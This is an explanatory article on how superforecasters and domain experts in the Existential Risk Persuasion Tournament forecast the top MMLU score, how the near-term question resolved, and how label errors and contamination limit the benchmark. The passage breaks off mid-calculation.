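# The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's Forecasts of the Top MMLU Score

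## What the tournament asked about MMLU

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the chances of catastrophe and human extinction by 2100. They also answered many shorter-run questions, including what the top AI score would be on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The institute has since determined the answer to the near-term part of that question, using the question's criteria, and compared the forecasts with it. The score was higher than most participants expected.

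### The tournament

Eighty-nine of the participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. The other eighty were domain experts, whom the institute recruited for their knowledge of a risk area such as AI, biosecurity, climate or nuclear weapons. (Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) swaps the two figures.) The superforecasters had earned their record mainly on short-range questions about geopolitics and economics, and Hadshar notes that there was little evidence that their advantage carried over to technical fields like AI.

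Only some of the tournament's experts worked on AI, and few participants answered all 172 questions. For example, Hadshar counts 32 to 34 superforecasters and nine AI experts who answered the question on the arrival date of "advanced AI". If the MMLU question drew similar numbers, so few experts answered it that one or two could have shifted the experts' median by changing their forecasts.

The institute wanted to study persuasion as well as foresight. Participants went through four stages, first working alone and later in teams, where they compared forecasts, argued and revised. Each team wrote a rationale summarising its members' main arguments. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good rationales. For questions too distant to score within a reasonable time, it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will forecast. The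 Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes bonus payments for people who both gave persuasive reasons and accurately predicted others' views. The near-term MMLU question did not need reciprocal scoring because its answer would be known within a few years.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion left both sides roughly where they had started on the big risks. Some of the reasons were mundane. In comments under the institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded. Another commenter cited dropout rates of 19% among superforecasters and 51% among experts. Participants also had much else to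 attend to besides a forecast on one AI benchmark.

The dates of the forecasts matter too, because language models were improving quickly. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the median submission date was in July 2022 for the first stage and in October 2022 for the last. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

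### The test

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU in the 2020 paper *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. They gathered 15,908 questions, largely from practice material for real exams, and sorted them into 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history, law and medicine. Every question has four options and one official answer. A system's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly.

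One physics item goes roughly like this. A ball dropped from rest accelerates downward at 9.8 metres per second squared. If you throw it downward instead, and ignore air resistance, what is its acceleration just after it leaves your hand? The options are 9.8, more than 9.8, less than 9.8, and impossible to tell without the speed of the throw. The answer is 9.8, because only gravity acts on the ball after it leaves the hand. Many items in the professional subjects are much longer and require specialist knowledge.

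Blind guessing earns 25% on average, so the useful part of the scale starts there. Suppose, as a simplification, that a system knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random. Its expected score is then

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

By the formula, a score of 67.5% corresponds to knowing about 57% of the answers, and a score of 40% to knowing only 20%, so a score of 40% is less impressive than it sounds. The formula is a simplification, since real systems can often rule out one or two options even when they don't know the answer.

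Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level human accuracy at 89.8%. They used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile on each exam where that figure existed and made an educated guess for the rest, rather than giving the whole test to a panel of experts. The estimate therefore represents many specialists, each answering in their own field. Non-specialists they recruited online scored 34.5%.

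Testers usually run MMLU with few-shot prompting. They put a few solved questions from the same subject, normally five, before the new one, and the model continues the pattern by choosing an option. The examples show the model the format without changing its parameters. Fine-tuning does change the parameters, by training the model further on chosen data. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. All three techniques can change the score, so anyone asking about "the best score" has to specify which of them count.

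### Dates, rules and format

The XPT asked participants to forecast the highest MMLU score that any AI system would have credibly reached, under the question's rules, by a near date and a far one.

Sources differ on the earlier of the two forecast dates, but 2024 is the better supported. Steinhardt, who worked from the tournament's published data, gives the dates as 2024 and 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 announcement uses "short-run" for 2024 and "medium-run" for 2030, and the institute's later article, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, compares the short-run forecasts on hydrogen prices and carbon capture with figures for 2024. A September 2025 post by the institute on X gives June 2025 instead. That date probably comes from the cut-off for the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential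 Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The 2030 part of the question is still open.

The Forecasting Research Institute published the tournament's data and code as *xpt-lib*. Its QuestionInfo.csv file contains the question's exact wording, the resolution criteria and the clarifications that the institute issued to forecasters.

A parallel set of questions illustrates the choices involved in writing such criteria. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of MMLU scores on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They came from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, later adopted the same rules for the last three dates and published them in *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*. The XPT had its own rules, which may differ in detail, but anyone who asks about a top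 score has to make the same choices.

Under the Hypermind rules, a score counted if it appeared in a published paper or came through a laboratory's official channels, such as a blog post or press release, even if the model itself was private. A named leaderboard settled doubtful cases. These rules let the answer follow the best current results closely, but they rely on laboratories' own reports. They also exclude capabilities that nobody has written up, so a state-of-the-art score is a lower bound on what existing systems could have achieved. Steinhardt, for example, mentions several techniques that seemed likely to raise MMLU scores in 2023 but that no one had formally documented on the test.

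The rules excluded models "specifically trained on data from the MMLU dataset". This ruled out fine-tuning on the test's own questions but left developers free to use more text, better text or a larger model. The word "specifically" could allow models trained on exam questions by accident, which may happen when the training data includes a large part of the web.

The rules set no limit on prompting. Steinhardt had listed better chain-of-thought prompting among the likely sources of improvement on MMLU, which makes sense only if scores obtained that way were eligible. Tools were more contentious. In the discussion under his article, a commenter who had helped collect human scores for MATH, a companion benchmark of competition mathematics problems, argued that a calculator would spoil that test because a short program can try a thousand candidate answers. The commenter saw no problem with calculators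 on MMLU, since many of the exams it draws on allow them.

Nearly all the forecasters were unaware that a better score already existed. One participant in both the XPT and the Hypermind contest wrote that they had recused themselves from the MMLU question because they knew the result of GPT-4, then an unreleased OpenAI model, many months before the public did. Other readers disagreed over whether using such knowledge would have been welcome or a breach of confidence.

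According to the Forecasting Research Institute, XPT participants answered some questions by giving their 5th, 25th, 50th (median), 75th and 95th percentiles. The MMLU question was evidently one of these, because Steinhardt shows the spread of both groups' forecasts with the median and 95th percentile marked. A forecaster's 5th percentile is the value they think the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, and the other percentiles work the same way. For example, a hypothetical participant who entered 70, 76, 80, 85 and 92 would think the score equally likely to land above or below 80%, with a 50% chance of falling between 76% and 85% and a 5% chance of exceeding 92%.

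These numbers can be used to check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Over many questions, the answer should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile about one time in twenty. The format also lets forecasters choose how wide their forecasts are. The participant who had entered both contests recalled that Hypermind's interface had capped the width of distributions, which could force forecasters to look more certain than they were.

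### The starting score and the ceiling

When forecasting opened, the highest known MMLU score was about 67.5%, achieved by Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind had described that spring. Participants who looked into the benchmark's history could find that forecasters had underestimated progress before. A year earlier, Hypermind forecasters had expected a score of about 57% for June 2022, and according to Metaculus, the actual score was well above their prediction intervals.

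There was also reason to think that 67.5% understated what existing systems could do. Google had just published Minerva, a model with unusually strong results in mathematics. Steinhardt calculated that combining it with Chinchilla would give 74.2% on MMLU, without the need for a new model.

The state of the art is the best score so far, so it does not fall when a later model does worse. Unless a judge rejected Chinchilla's score of 67.5%, the answer for 2024 had to lie between 67.5% and 100%, a range of 32.5 percentage points. Errors in the test's official answers put the highest attainable score slightly below 100%.

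A quantity such as the computing power used to train a model has no such limit, and forecasters often extend its past growth along a straight line. On MMLU, that method gives an impossible score for 2030. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 43.9% in the paper that introduced the test in September 2020. The rise from there to 67.5% in June 2022 is 23.6 points in 21 months, or about 13.5 points a year. A straight line at that rate reaches 94.5% in mid-2024 and passes 100% before the end of that year.

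One remedy is to work with the odds of a correct answer instead of the percentage. If *s* is the score as a fraction, the log-odds are

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

The log-odds of *s* can grow without limit, while *s* itself can only approach 1. GPT-3's score has log-odds of about −0.25 and Chinchilla's about 0.73. Steady growth on that scale gives about 86% in mid-2024 and a little over 99% in mid-2030. Two data points are a weak basis for a trend, and progress may not follow either curve. Still, the choice of scale alone moves the mid-2024 extrapolation by eight percentage points, a quarter of the range open to forecasters.

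The ceiling also affects the shape of a reasonable forecast. A participant with a median of 85% could allow for an error of 20 points below the median, but only 15 points above it. A gain of the same number of points also represents more progress near the ceiling. Going from 67.5% to 72.5% removes about 15% of the remaining mistakes, whereas going from 90% to 95% removes half of them. A forecast that is five points too low therefore misses a larger improvement near the top of the scale than in the middle.

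## What superforecasters and experts predicted

By the end of the XPT in October 2022, the superforecasters gave roughly a 5% chance to a 2024 MMLU score above 90%. The domain experts expected more progress, and their 95th percentile was probably around 92%. Both figures are estimates based on a comparison that Steinhardt published in August 2023. The exact percentiles are in the data files that the Forecasting Research Institute released.

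### Estimating the two groups' percentiles

Steinhardt checked the probability that Metaculus forecasters gave, a year later, to the 2024 score exceeding each group's 95th percentile. For the superforecasters, it was about 50%, so their 95th percentile was close to the Metaculus median for June 2024, a score of about 90%.

The Metaculus forecast gave about a 30% chance that the top score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile. The forecast's median was about 90%, so the experts' 95th percentile was above that. GPT-4 had already scored 86.4%, so half of the forecast's probability lay between 86.4% and about 90%, or roughly 13 percentage points of probability for each point of score. At the same density, the next 20 percentage points of probability would cover about 1.5 points of score, which would put the experts' 95th percentile a little under 92%. Probability usually thins out towards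 the tail, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

Both groups' medians were below 90%, and the experts' median was higher. Steinhardt notes that the gap between the median and the 95th percentile was smaller for the experts than for the superforecasters. If the experts' 95th percentile was also a point or two higher, their median must have exceeded the superforecasters' by more than that.

The same evidence gives only a lower limit for the superforecasters' 2030 forecasts. The record score cannot fall, so a consistent forecaster's percentiles for 2030 are at least as high as those for 2024. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2030 was therefore between about 90% and 100%.

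The superforecasters' 95th percentile of 90% for 2024 lies between the log-odds extrapolation of 86% and the straight-line extrapolation of 94.5%, so past scores alone do not show how cautious it was. Other forecasters with access to the same public results expected much higher scores. According to Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022), the Metaculus crowd's median in July 2022 was 88% for June 2024 and 93% for June 2025. Three months later, the XPT superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a 2024 score above 90%, about two points higher than the Metaculus median for that year.

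### Reasons and revisions

Forecasts changed most clearly between the tournament's first and last stages on the companion question about MATH. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%. Minerva had just raised the record from about 7% to 50%, and many superforecasters had apparently not taken this into account. They gave much higher forecasts in the last stage. The experts had started higher, perhaps because more of them had heard of Minerva before the first deadline.

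Minerva mattered less for MMLU because only a third of its subjects are scientific or mathematical, and Steinhardt does not report a similar first-stage failure there. However, in October 2022 Google published a score of 75.2% on MMLU for another of its models, Flan-PaLM. Only some participants may have known about this result when they submitted their last forecasts.

In the last stage, at least some participants cited Steinhardt's review of the first Hypermind forecasts as a reason to forecast high. Those forecasts had predicted a MATH score of 12.7% for June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. One participant took this "as a warning to not underestimate future progress". The argument also applied to MMLU, since Hypermind's forecasters had underestimated that score too, though by less.

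Participants probably made low forecasts partly because they expected developers to spend little on training. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the superforecasters' median forecast for training spending in 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. The research group Epoch estimated that spending had already reached $60 million in 2023. The superforecasters also expected spending to grow by only about 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. Such slow growth would have been a reason to expect smaller gains on MMLU, because larger models had produced much of the past improvement. This explanation is inferred from forecasts on a related question, and participants may have had other reasons.

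Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reported in 2023 that, on a related question, both groups had expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100 million to $180 million. A reader who had looked up the details commented that the experts had started much higher, then lowered their forecasts after talking with the superforecasters, who raised theirs only slightly. The reader thought the experts' forecasts looked too low before the discussion and worse after it. If something similar happened on MMLU, the experts' final forecasts were more cautious than their initial ones.

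### How Steinhardt reached 82%

Steinhardt wrote out the reasoning behind his own forecast for June 2023. He made the forecast in a one-hour session with his research group, who listed considerations, looked up past results, made initial forecasts and revised them after discussion.

The group began with the historical record from GPT-3 to Chinchilla, with one result in between, the 60.0% that DeepMind's Gopher scored in December 2021. Scores had risen by 0.8 to 2.5 points a month, depending on the period chosen. The group settled on 1.2, close to the average for the whole period. On other language benchmarks, progress had often slowed after an initial jump. The group thought MMLU was already past its jump and guessed that progress would continue at three-quarters of its earlier pace, or 10.8 points a year.

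Next they considered Minerva. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics make up 19 of the 57 subjects. Chinchilla scored 54.9% on those subjects, while Minerva scored 75.0% when it generated many solutions to each question and took the most common answer. Using Minerva for those subjects and Chinchilla for the rest would therefore add

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

to Chinchilla's 67.5%, which gives the 74.2% mentioned earlier. Someone still had to train a model with both strengths, and the two models belonged to different organisations, so Steinhardt gave this a 65% chance of happening within the year. He estimated that other improvements within easy reach could add another five points. The candidates included better chain-of-thought prompting, calculators and further work on the scientific subjects. He gave only a 20% chance to major advances in retrieval, where a model looks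 up reference material before answering, that developers would also use on MMLU.

| Assumption | MMLU score in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| No new record | 67.5% |
| Chinchilla and Minerva combined | 74.2% |
| The combination plus other improvements within reach | 79.2% |
| The combination plus a year of slower growth | 85% |
| The combination plus a year of growth at the old pace | 89% |

Both growth estimates start from 74.2%, a score that no system had achieved. Starting from 67.5% would have given about 78% with the slowdown and 82% without it. The historical growth rate presumably already reflected advances like Minerva, so adding Minerva separately may have counted some progress twice. Still, the higher starting point brought the estimates closer to the actual result. The record rose by 18.9 points in the year to June 2023, or about 1.6 points a month, so progress sped up, although the group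 had expected it to slow down.

Steinhardt leaned towards a median of 83%, then lowered it slightly to allow for the chance that no new leading language model would appear. He counted six papers since the start of 2019 that had introduced such models, about 1.7 a year. If papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year with none is e^(−1.7), or about 18%. If none appeared, he expected the score to stay between 67.5% and 74.2%. His final forecast gave an 18% chance of a score below 74%, 25% below 77%, 50% below 82% and 75% below 89%.

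GPT-4's 86.4% was at the 66th percentile of this distribution. Steinhardt had correctly expected most of the gain to come from general improvements to language models, though he later concluded that he had probably underrated the effect of scale. GPT-4 reached its score with an ordinary five-example prompt, without retrieval or the improved chain-of-thought prompting on his list. He had also overlooked that developers usually train larger models on more data, which improves scores further.

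### Hypermind and Metaculus

Hypermind's forecasters did much worse on MMLU, in two successive years. Some accounts call them superforecasters, but they were not the XPT's group. Their 2021 forecast for June 2022 was 57.1%, 10.4 points too low. They had only modest incentives to work hard on it. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for four yearly questions and 60 to 70 participants, or about $20 per person per question.

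The platform limited how wide forecasts could be, which may also have contributed to the miss. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, complained in his notes on the MMLU question about how low the limit was. He later estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the actual score if he could have drawn the distribution he wanted, so even by his own estimate the limit probably doesn't explain the miss.

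In July 2022, after the first miss, Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, only five points above the existing record and below the 74.2% that Steinhardt had calculated from published results. He said at the time that Hypermind's median seemed too low. Forecasting stayed open until 14 August, about four weeks after he published his own forecast, but 86.4% was still far outside the range of the final Hypermind distribution. Flan-PaLM had passed the July median by October 2022, eight months before the forecast date.

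The participant who skipped the MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's result suggested reasons for Hypermind's poor forecasts. They thought its forecasters were less well informed, and suspected that seeing the current score plotted on the site had anchored some of them to it. They also wondered whether some of the forecasts were left over from the year before. If this participant was one of the XPT's few AI experts, their missing forecast, which would have been very high, could have raised that group's median slightly.

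The Metaculus crowd's July 2022 MMLU forecast for June 2023 was slightly higher than Steinhardt's, and so slightly more accurate. The two forecasts were not fully independent, because Steinhardt compared his numbers with the crowd's before finalising them. He left his MMLU forecast unchanged because it already agreed with the crowd's.

The final median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.6% for June 2023, which was almost exactly right. The middle half of the distribution ran from 85.6% to 87.9%, whereas Steinhardt's equivalent range in July 2022 was 77% to 89%. Such a narrow forecast was almost certainly made after OpenAI published GPT-4's score in March 2023, so it should not count as evidence of foresight.

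### Steinhardt's ranking

In August 2023, Steinhardt ranked the forecasters on their MATH and MMLU forecasts combined. He put Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and finally Hypermind. He could compare the June 2023 forecasts from Metaculus, Hypermind and himself with actual scores, but not those from the XPT groups, whose earliest forecasts were for 2024.

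He judged the XPT groups by indirect signs instead. A 2024 forecast was definitely bad if the record had already passed it, and probably bad if it was far from what current trends suggested. He also counted a large difference from the latest Metaculus forecast against it, because Metaculus had an extra year of information. The superforecasters did worst on this last test, because Metaculus now put the chance of an MMLU score above their 95th percentile at about 50%, rather than the 5% their forecast implied.

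The ranking's main weakness is that it used one forecast to judge another. Metaculus had done well in 2023, but on only two questions, and its 2024 forecast could also have been wrong. Its forecasters had seen GPT-4's score, which almost no one in the XPT could have seen. A sensible forecast from 2022 can look poor after one surprising result, and even well-calibrated forecasters should occasionally see surprises that large. Steinhardt was also ranking himself, though he acknowledged that his own record rested on two questions and wrote that the superforecasters had "probably" underpredicted progress.

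Steinhardt's comparison was more reliable for forecasts made at about the same time. For MATH in 2024, his median was 80.7% and the XPT experts' was 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. Metaculus gave a 7% chance of a score above his 95th percentile and a 15% chance of one above theirs. By that measure, his forecast allowed better for fast progress, even though the medians were almost the same. He attributed the difference to having practised calibration more.

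The ranking also changed his view of experts. A year earlier, he had thought that AI researchers underestimated progress even more than professional forecasters did, but he had based this mostly on his own expectations and informal conversations. The XPT had asked experts for explicit probabilities and paid for accuracy, and he suspected that this made them more careful. He also thought that experts who agree to register forecasts might be better at forecasting than those who don't. The Forecasting Research Institute later calculated that the experts had given the eventual MMLU outcome a 25% probability and the superforecasters 7.2%, which supports his ranking of the two XPT groups.

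## How scores rose and the question resolved

The top MMLU score passed 90% in December 2023 and reached 92.3% in September 2024, when OpenAI published results for its model o1. The near-term XPT question probably resolved at 92.3%, because that was the record at the end of 2024.

### From Chinchilla to o3

| Date | Model | MMLU score | Wrong answers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Chinchilla | 67.5% | 32.5% | Five examples |
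| October 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 75.2% | 24.8% | Several chains of thought, most common answer |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | 13.6% | Five examples |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 90.0% | 10.0% | 32 chains of thought, with a rule for when to trust the vote |
| September 2024 | o1 | 92.3% | 7.7% | One attempt, with long reasoning before the answer |
| April 2025 | o3 | 93.3% | 6.7% | As o1, at the highest reasoning setting |

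Chinchilla's gain came from more training data. DeepMind trained it with about as much computing power as Gopher, which had scored 60.0%, but made the model a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text.

Google made Flan-PaLM by further training an existing language model, PaLM, on more than 1,800 tasks phrased as instructions, excluding MMLU. With ordinary five-example prompts, this training raised the score from 69.3% to 72.2%. Sampling several chains of thought for each question and taking the most common answer added the other three points. Google's paper dates PaLM's 69.3% to April 2022, so the record before the tournament may have been slightly higher than the 67.5% that Steinhardt and Metaculus used.

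GPT-4 then raised the top score by 11.2 points in five months, the largest increase in the table. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 70.0% with the same kind of prompt, so the gain came from the model rather than from how OpenAI ran the test. Steinhardt attributes the gain to scale, but OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or training data, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of more computing power from that of better text. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the XPT was still running.

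The next change in method came with o1, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before answering. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful outputs. In OpenAI's comparison, its earlier model GPT-4o scored 88.0% and o1 scored 92.3%, each with one attempt per question. In results OpenAI published in 2025, o1's successor, o3, reached 93.3%. Developers have since reported MMLU scores less often, so 93.3% is a lower bound on the record in December 2026.

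### Two scores for Gemini Ultra

Google's report on Gemini Ultra gives two MMLU scores, 83.7% and 90.0%. The lower one comes from the usual five-example prompt. For the higher one, the model wrote 32 chains of thought for each question, and Google used the majority answer if enough of them agreed. Otherwise, Google used the answer the model gave without a chain of thought. Google set the threshold for agreement using a separate set of MMLU questions reserved for such adjustments.

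The threshold rule produced most of the gain. In Google's breakdown, direct answers scored 84.0%, a majority vote over 32 chains of thought scored 85.0%, and the vote with the threshold scored 90.0%.

Which model scored higher also depended on the method. Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% to GPT-4's 87.3% with 32 chains of thought, but 83.7% to GPT-4's 86.4% with five examples. Google presented Gemini Ultra as the first model to exceed the 89.8% estimate for human experts, though only its 90.0% score did so. Within a week, Microsoft researchers obtained 90.1% from GPT-4, then nine months old, with a more elaborate prompting procedure. Prompting alone had raised GPT-4's score 3.7 points above its five-example result.

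If the rules leave prompting open, a forecast of the top score has to account for both the best model and the most effort that anyone will put into getting answers out of it.

### The score at resolution

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its results gives the probability each group assigned to the MMLU outcome, but not the score, the model or the exact date. Readers therefore have to infer the score from the record.

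If the question closed at the end of 2024, the answer was the 92.3% scored by OpenAI's o1. Another of the tournament's AI questions, described in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, ran to the end of that year, which suggests this one did too. In Metaculus' *On January 1, 2025, which frontier AI lab* (2024), 44 forecasters predicted which company's publicly available model would have the highest MMLU score on that date. That question resolved to OpenAI, which independently supports OpenAI having held the record then.

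If the cut-off was 30 June 2024, the date in the Hypermind contest, the top score would be just above 90%. Anthropic had reported 90.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that month, using five examples and chain-of-thought prompting. If the cut-off was June 2025, the date in the institute's post on X, the top score would be o3's 93.3%. All three candidate scores are above 90%, which was roughly the superforecasters' 95th percentile.

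The most likely answer is 92.3%, but this is uncertain because the institute's probabilities fit it less well. The institute says the experts gave the outcome a 25% chance, whereas a 95th percentile of around 92% would leave only about 5% for anything higher. A resolved score nearer 90% would reduce the mismatch. The mismatch could also arise if the institute averaged everyone's probabilities, which gives a few participants with very high forecasts more influence than taking the group's median percentiles does. The experts' 95th percentile is also an estimate.

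### Faulty questions and the attainable maximum

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, measured how much of the test is faulty. They drew 100 questions at random from each of the 57 subjects, and 14 experts checked all 5,700, looking up the original source where they could find it. The experts asked whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and then whether that option matched the official answer.

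More than 9% of the sampled questions were faulty. That figure weights small and large subjects equally, so the researchers adjusted for the sampling and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. Some subjects were much worse than others. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had a fault, and about a third had a plainly wrong official answer. Many of these errors probably arose when the test's compilers extracted questions from a textbook. In college chemistry, some questions took up several lines in the source, and part of the question became option A while option D was lost. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that the test does not include.

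Three of the checkers classified the same questions in five error-prone subjects, and they did not always agree on which were faulty. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.64 in human sexuality to a perfect 1.0 in formal logic. The 6.49% is therefore a good estimate, but it depends partly on the checkers' judgement.

The attainable maximum depends on what happens on the faulty questions. Let *e* be their share of the test and *g* the fraction of them on which a perfectly knowledgeable answerer happens to choose the official answer. Then

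maximum score = (1 − *e*) + *e* × *g*.

With *e* = 0.0649, an answerer who never matched the official answer on a faulty question would score 93.5%, or 95.1% if they matched it a quarter of the time, as they would by blind guessing. The true *g* is probably higher, since a reader can often work out the intended meaning of an unclear question.

The virology results allow a rough check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on the whole subject and 91% on the sound questions. Sound questions made up 43% of the sample, so they account for about 39 of the 60 points. The other 21 points must come from the faulty 57%, so the model matched the official answer on about 37% of those. This calculation combines a score on all the virology questions with a fault rate from a sample, but putting 0.37 into the formula gives a maximum of 95.9%, so 95% to 96% is a reasonable working figure for the ceiling.

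### How the test saturated

The test set has about 14,000 questions. Chinchilla got about 4,600 of them wrong, which left plenty of room for a better model to score higher. As models improved, the leading ones all answered the easy and moderately hard questions correctly, so those questions no longer distinguished them. The later model o1 got about 1,080 questions wrong. If it matched the official answer on a quarter of the faulty questions, those questions account for roughly 680 of its errors, which leaves only about 400 that a more knowledgeable model could have avoided.

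At that point, small chance differences can change a ranking. In the virology comparison by Gema and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first once the researchers removed the faulty questions. It scored 93% and the models in fifth place scored 91%, a difference of one answer on the 43 sound questions.

One of their more striking examples is probably a glitch. They report that GPT-4 scored 91% on human sexuality overall but only 43% on the questions without faults. A single run could produce both scores only if most of the subject's questions were faulty, and human sexuality is not among the subjects for which they report a fault rate above 10%. More likely, the two scores came from runs that were set up or marked differently. The count of faulty questions does not depend on this comparison.

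The record rose by 18.9 points from Chinchilla to GPT-4, but by only 5.9 from GPT-4 to o1. The slowdown looks smaller when measured by the share of wrong answers removed, which was 58% in the first step and 43% in the second. If 4.9 points of error are unavoidable, as the 95.1% maximum implies, there was almost no slowdown by this measure, because avoidable errors fell from 27.6% of answers to 8.7% and then to 2.8%, a drop of about 68% each time.

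The same uncertainty affects any estimate of how fast scores rose. On the log-odds scale, the record rose by about 0.047 a month between GPT-3 and Chinchilla but slowed to 0.031 a month between GPT-4 and o3. If scores are instead taken as fractions of a 95.1% maximum, the rate increased from 0.050 to 0.066. MMLU scores alone are not enough to determine whether progress slowed or accelerated, because the answer depends on a few points of label error.

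### Leaked questions

Copies of MMLU have been online since 2020, so a model's training data may include both the questions and the answers. This problem, known as contamination, raises scores without any gain in knowledge.

Faulty questions offer one way to look for memorisation, because a model that has memorised the test should reproduce wrong official answers that a model reasoning well would often not give. Gema and colleagues found that models generally did worse on faulty questions, as expected, but did about as well or better on them in professional law and formal logic. They suggest memorisation as a possible cause. The law result could also have another explanation. Many of those questions are faulty only because they fail to say that US law applies, so a model that assumes US law will get the official answer. The formal logic result is harder to explain without memorisation, since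 many of the official answers are incorrect.

Deng and colleagues tested for contamination more directly in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2023) by hiding one of the wrong options in a question and asking the model to supply it. GPT-4 reproduced the missing MMLU option exactly 57% of the time, and ChatGPT 52%. Some options are easy to guess from the others, but a rate that high is difficult to reach without having seen at least part of the test. The experiment did not measure how many points any such exposure added to either model's score.

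Contamination could also raise a score above the 95% to 96% ceiling, because a model that had memorised the official answers would be marked correct even on the faulty questions. None of the scores in the table is above that ceiling.

### MMLU-Pro and the move to other tests

In June 2024, Wang and colleagues released MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions. They removed easy and faulty questions, added ones that need more reasoning, and raised the number of answer options from four to ten, so blind guessing scores 10% instead of 25%. GPT-4o scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 88% on the original.

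The room for improvement on MMLU-Pro soon shrank. CodeSOTA's *Reasoning benchmarks*, which collects scores from other sources, lists 85.1% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. If that figure is right, the model made 46% fewer errors than GPT-4o had nine months earlier. In January 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro from its main index.

By then, researchers had begun to build new tests on the grounds that scores above 90% on tests like MMLU no longer gave much information about the best models. One of these, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), introduced 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. Leading models scored low on it when it appeared.

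Developers still use the original MMLU, often to compare models before the final stages of training. OpenAI reported a score for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, but for finished models, many developers now report MMLU-Pro or translated versions of the original. Anthropic's results for Claude 4 in May 2025, for example, included a multilingual MMLU but not the English test alone. Epoch AI, which tracks benchmark results, now lists MMLU among tests whose scores come from developers, along with other older tests such as HellaSwag and GSM8K.

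### What the 2030 question can still reveal

If o3's score counts under the tournament's rules, the 2030 answer will be at least 93.3%. Without memorisation, it is unlikely to be much higher than 96%. The remaining range is about three points, compared with more than thirty when participants made their forecasts in 2022.

Any 2030 median below the record score of 93.3% is already too low, more than three years before the deadline. It is less clear whether the superforecasters as a group forecast too low, because their 95th percentile for 2030 was somewhere between about 90% and 100%, and the record may or may not have passed it. Forecasts close to 100% will probably turn out too high, mainly because of faults in the test rather than the limits of AI. Nobody had measured those faults in 2022, so a participant who expected near-perfect AI by 2030 could easily have entered 98% or 99%.

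The answer for 2030 will provide almost no evidence about how fast models improve after 2025. A forecaster who expected them to reach 93% in 2025 and one who expected it in 2029 could have entered the same forecast for 2030, and they would receive the same score. The record may also stay where it is because developers see no reason to publish a new result. A jump to 98% would be more surprising, but it would suggest leaked answers more than greater knowledge.

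The Forecasting Research Institute has described what it hopes to learn from the questions that resolve in 2030. Its main AI examples were the arrival of advanced AI, computer research spending and the share of people in work, none of which has an upper limit just above its present value.

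## What the miss shows about forecasters' calibration

Superforecasters gave the near-term MMLU outcome a 7.2% chance, and domain experts gave it 25%. These forecasts alone are not enough to show poor calibration, because events with a 7.2% chance should happen about one time in fourteen. The tournament's other AI questions, where progress also exceeded most forecasts, provide better evidence, as do forecasts that other groups made before and after the XPT.

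### From percentiles to a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute describes these figures as the probabilities each group assigned to "the achieved outcomes", but its summary doesn't define the phrase. It almost certainly means a score at least as high as the actual one. A forecaster who spread their probability over 20 or 30 points would give any exact score, such as 92.3%, far less than 25%. If the phrase meant the actual score or lower, most forecasters would have expected a higher score, and the institute reports the opposite.

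Participants gave only five percentiles, so anyone calculating such a probability has to fill in the values between them. The simplest way is to draw straight lines. Take the hypothetical participant from earlier, whose percentiles were 70, 76, 80, 85 and 92. A score of 90 is five-sevenths of the way from their 75th percentile (85) to their 95th (92), so it falls at percentile

75 + 20 × 5/7 = 89.3.

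That leaves a 10.7% chance of 90 or higher. A score of 92.3 is above the participant's 95th percentile, so the calculation needs an assumption about the last 5%. Spreading it evenly between 92 and 100 gives

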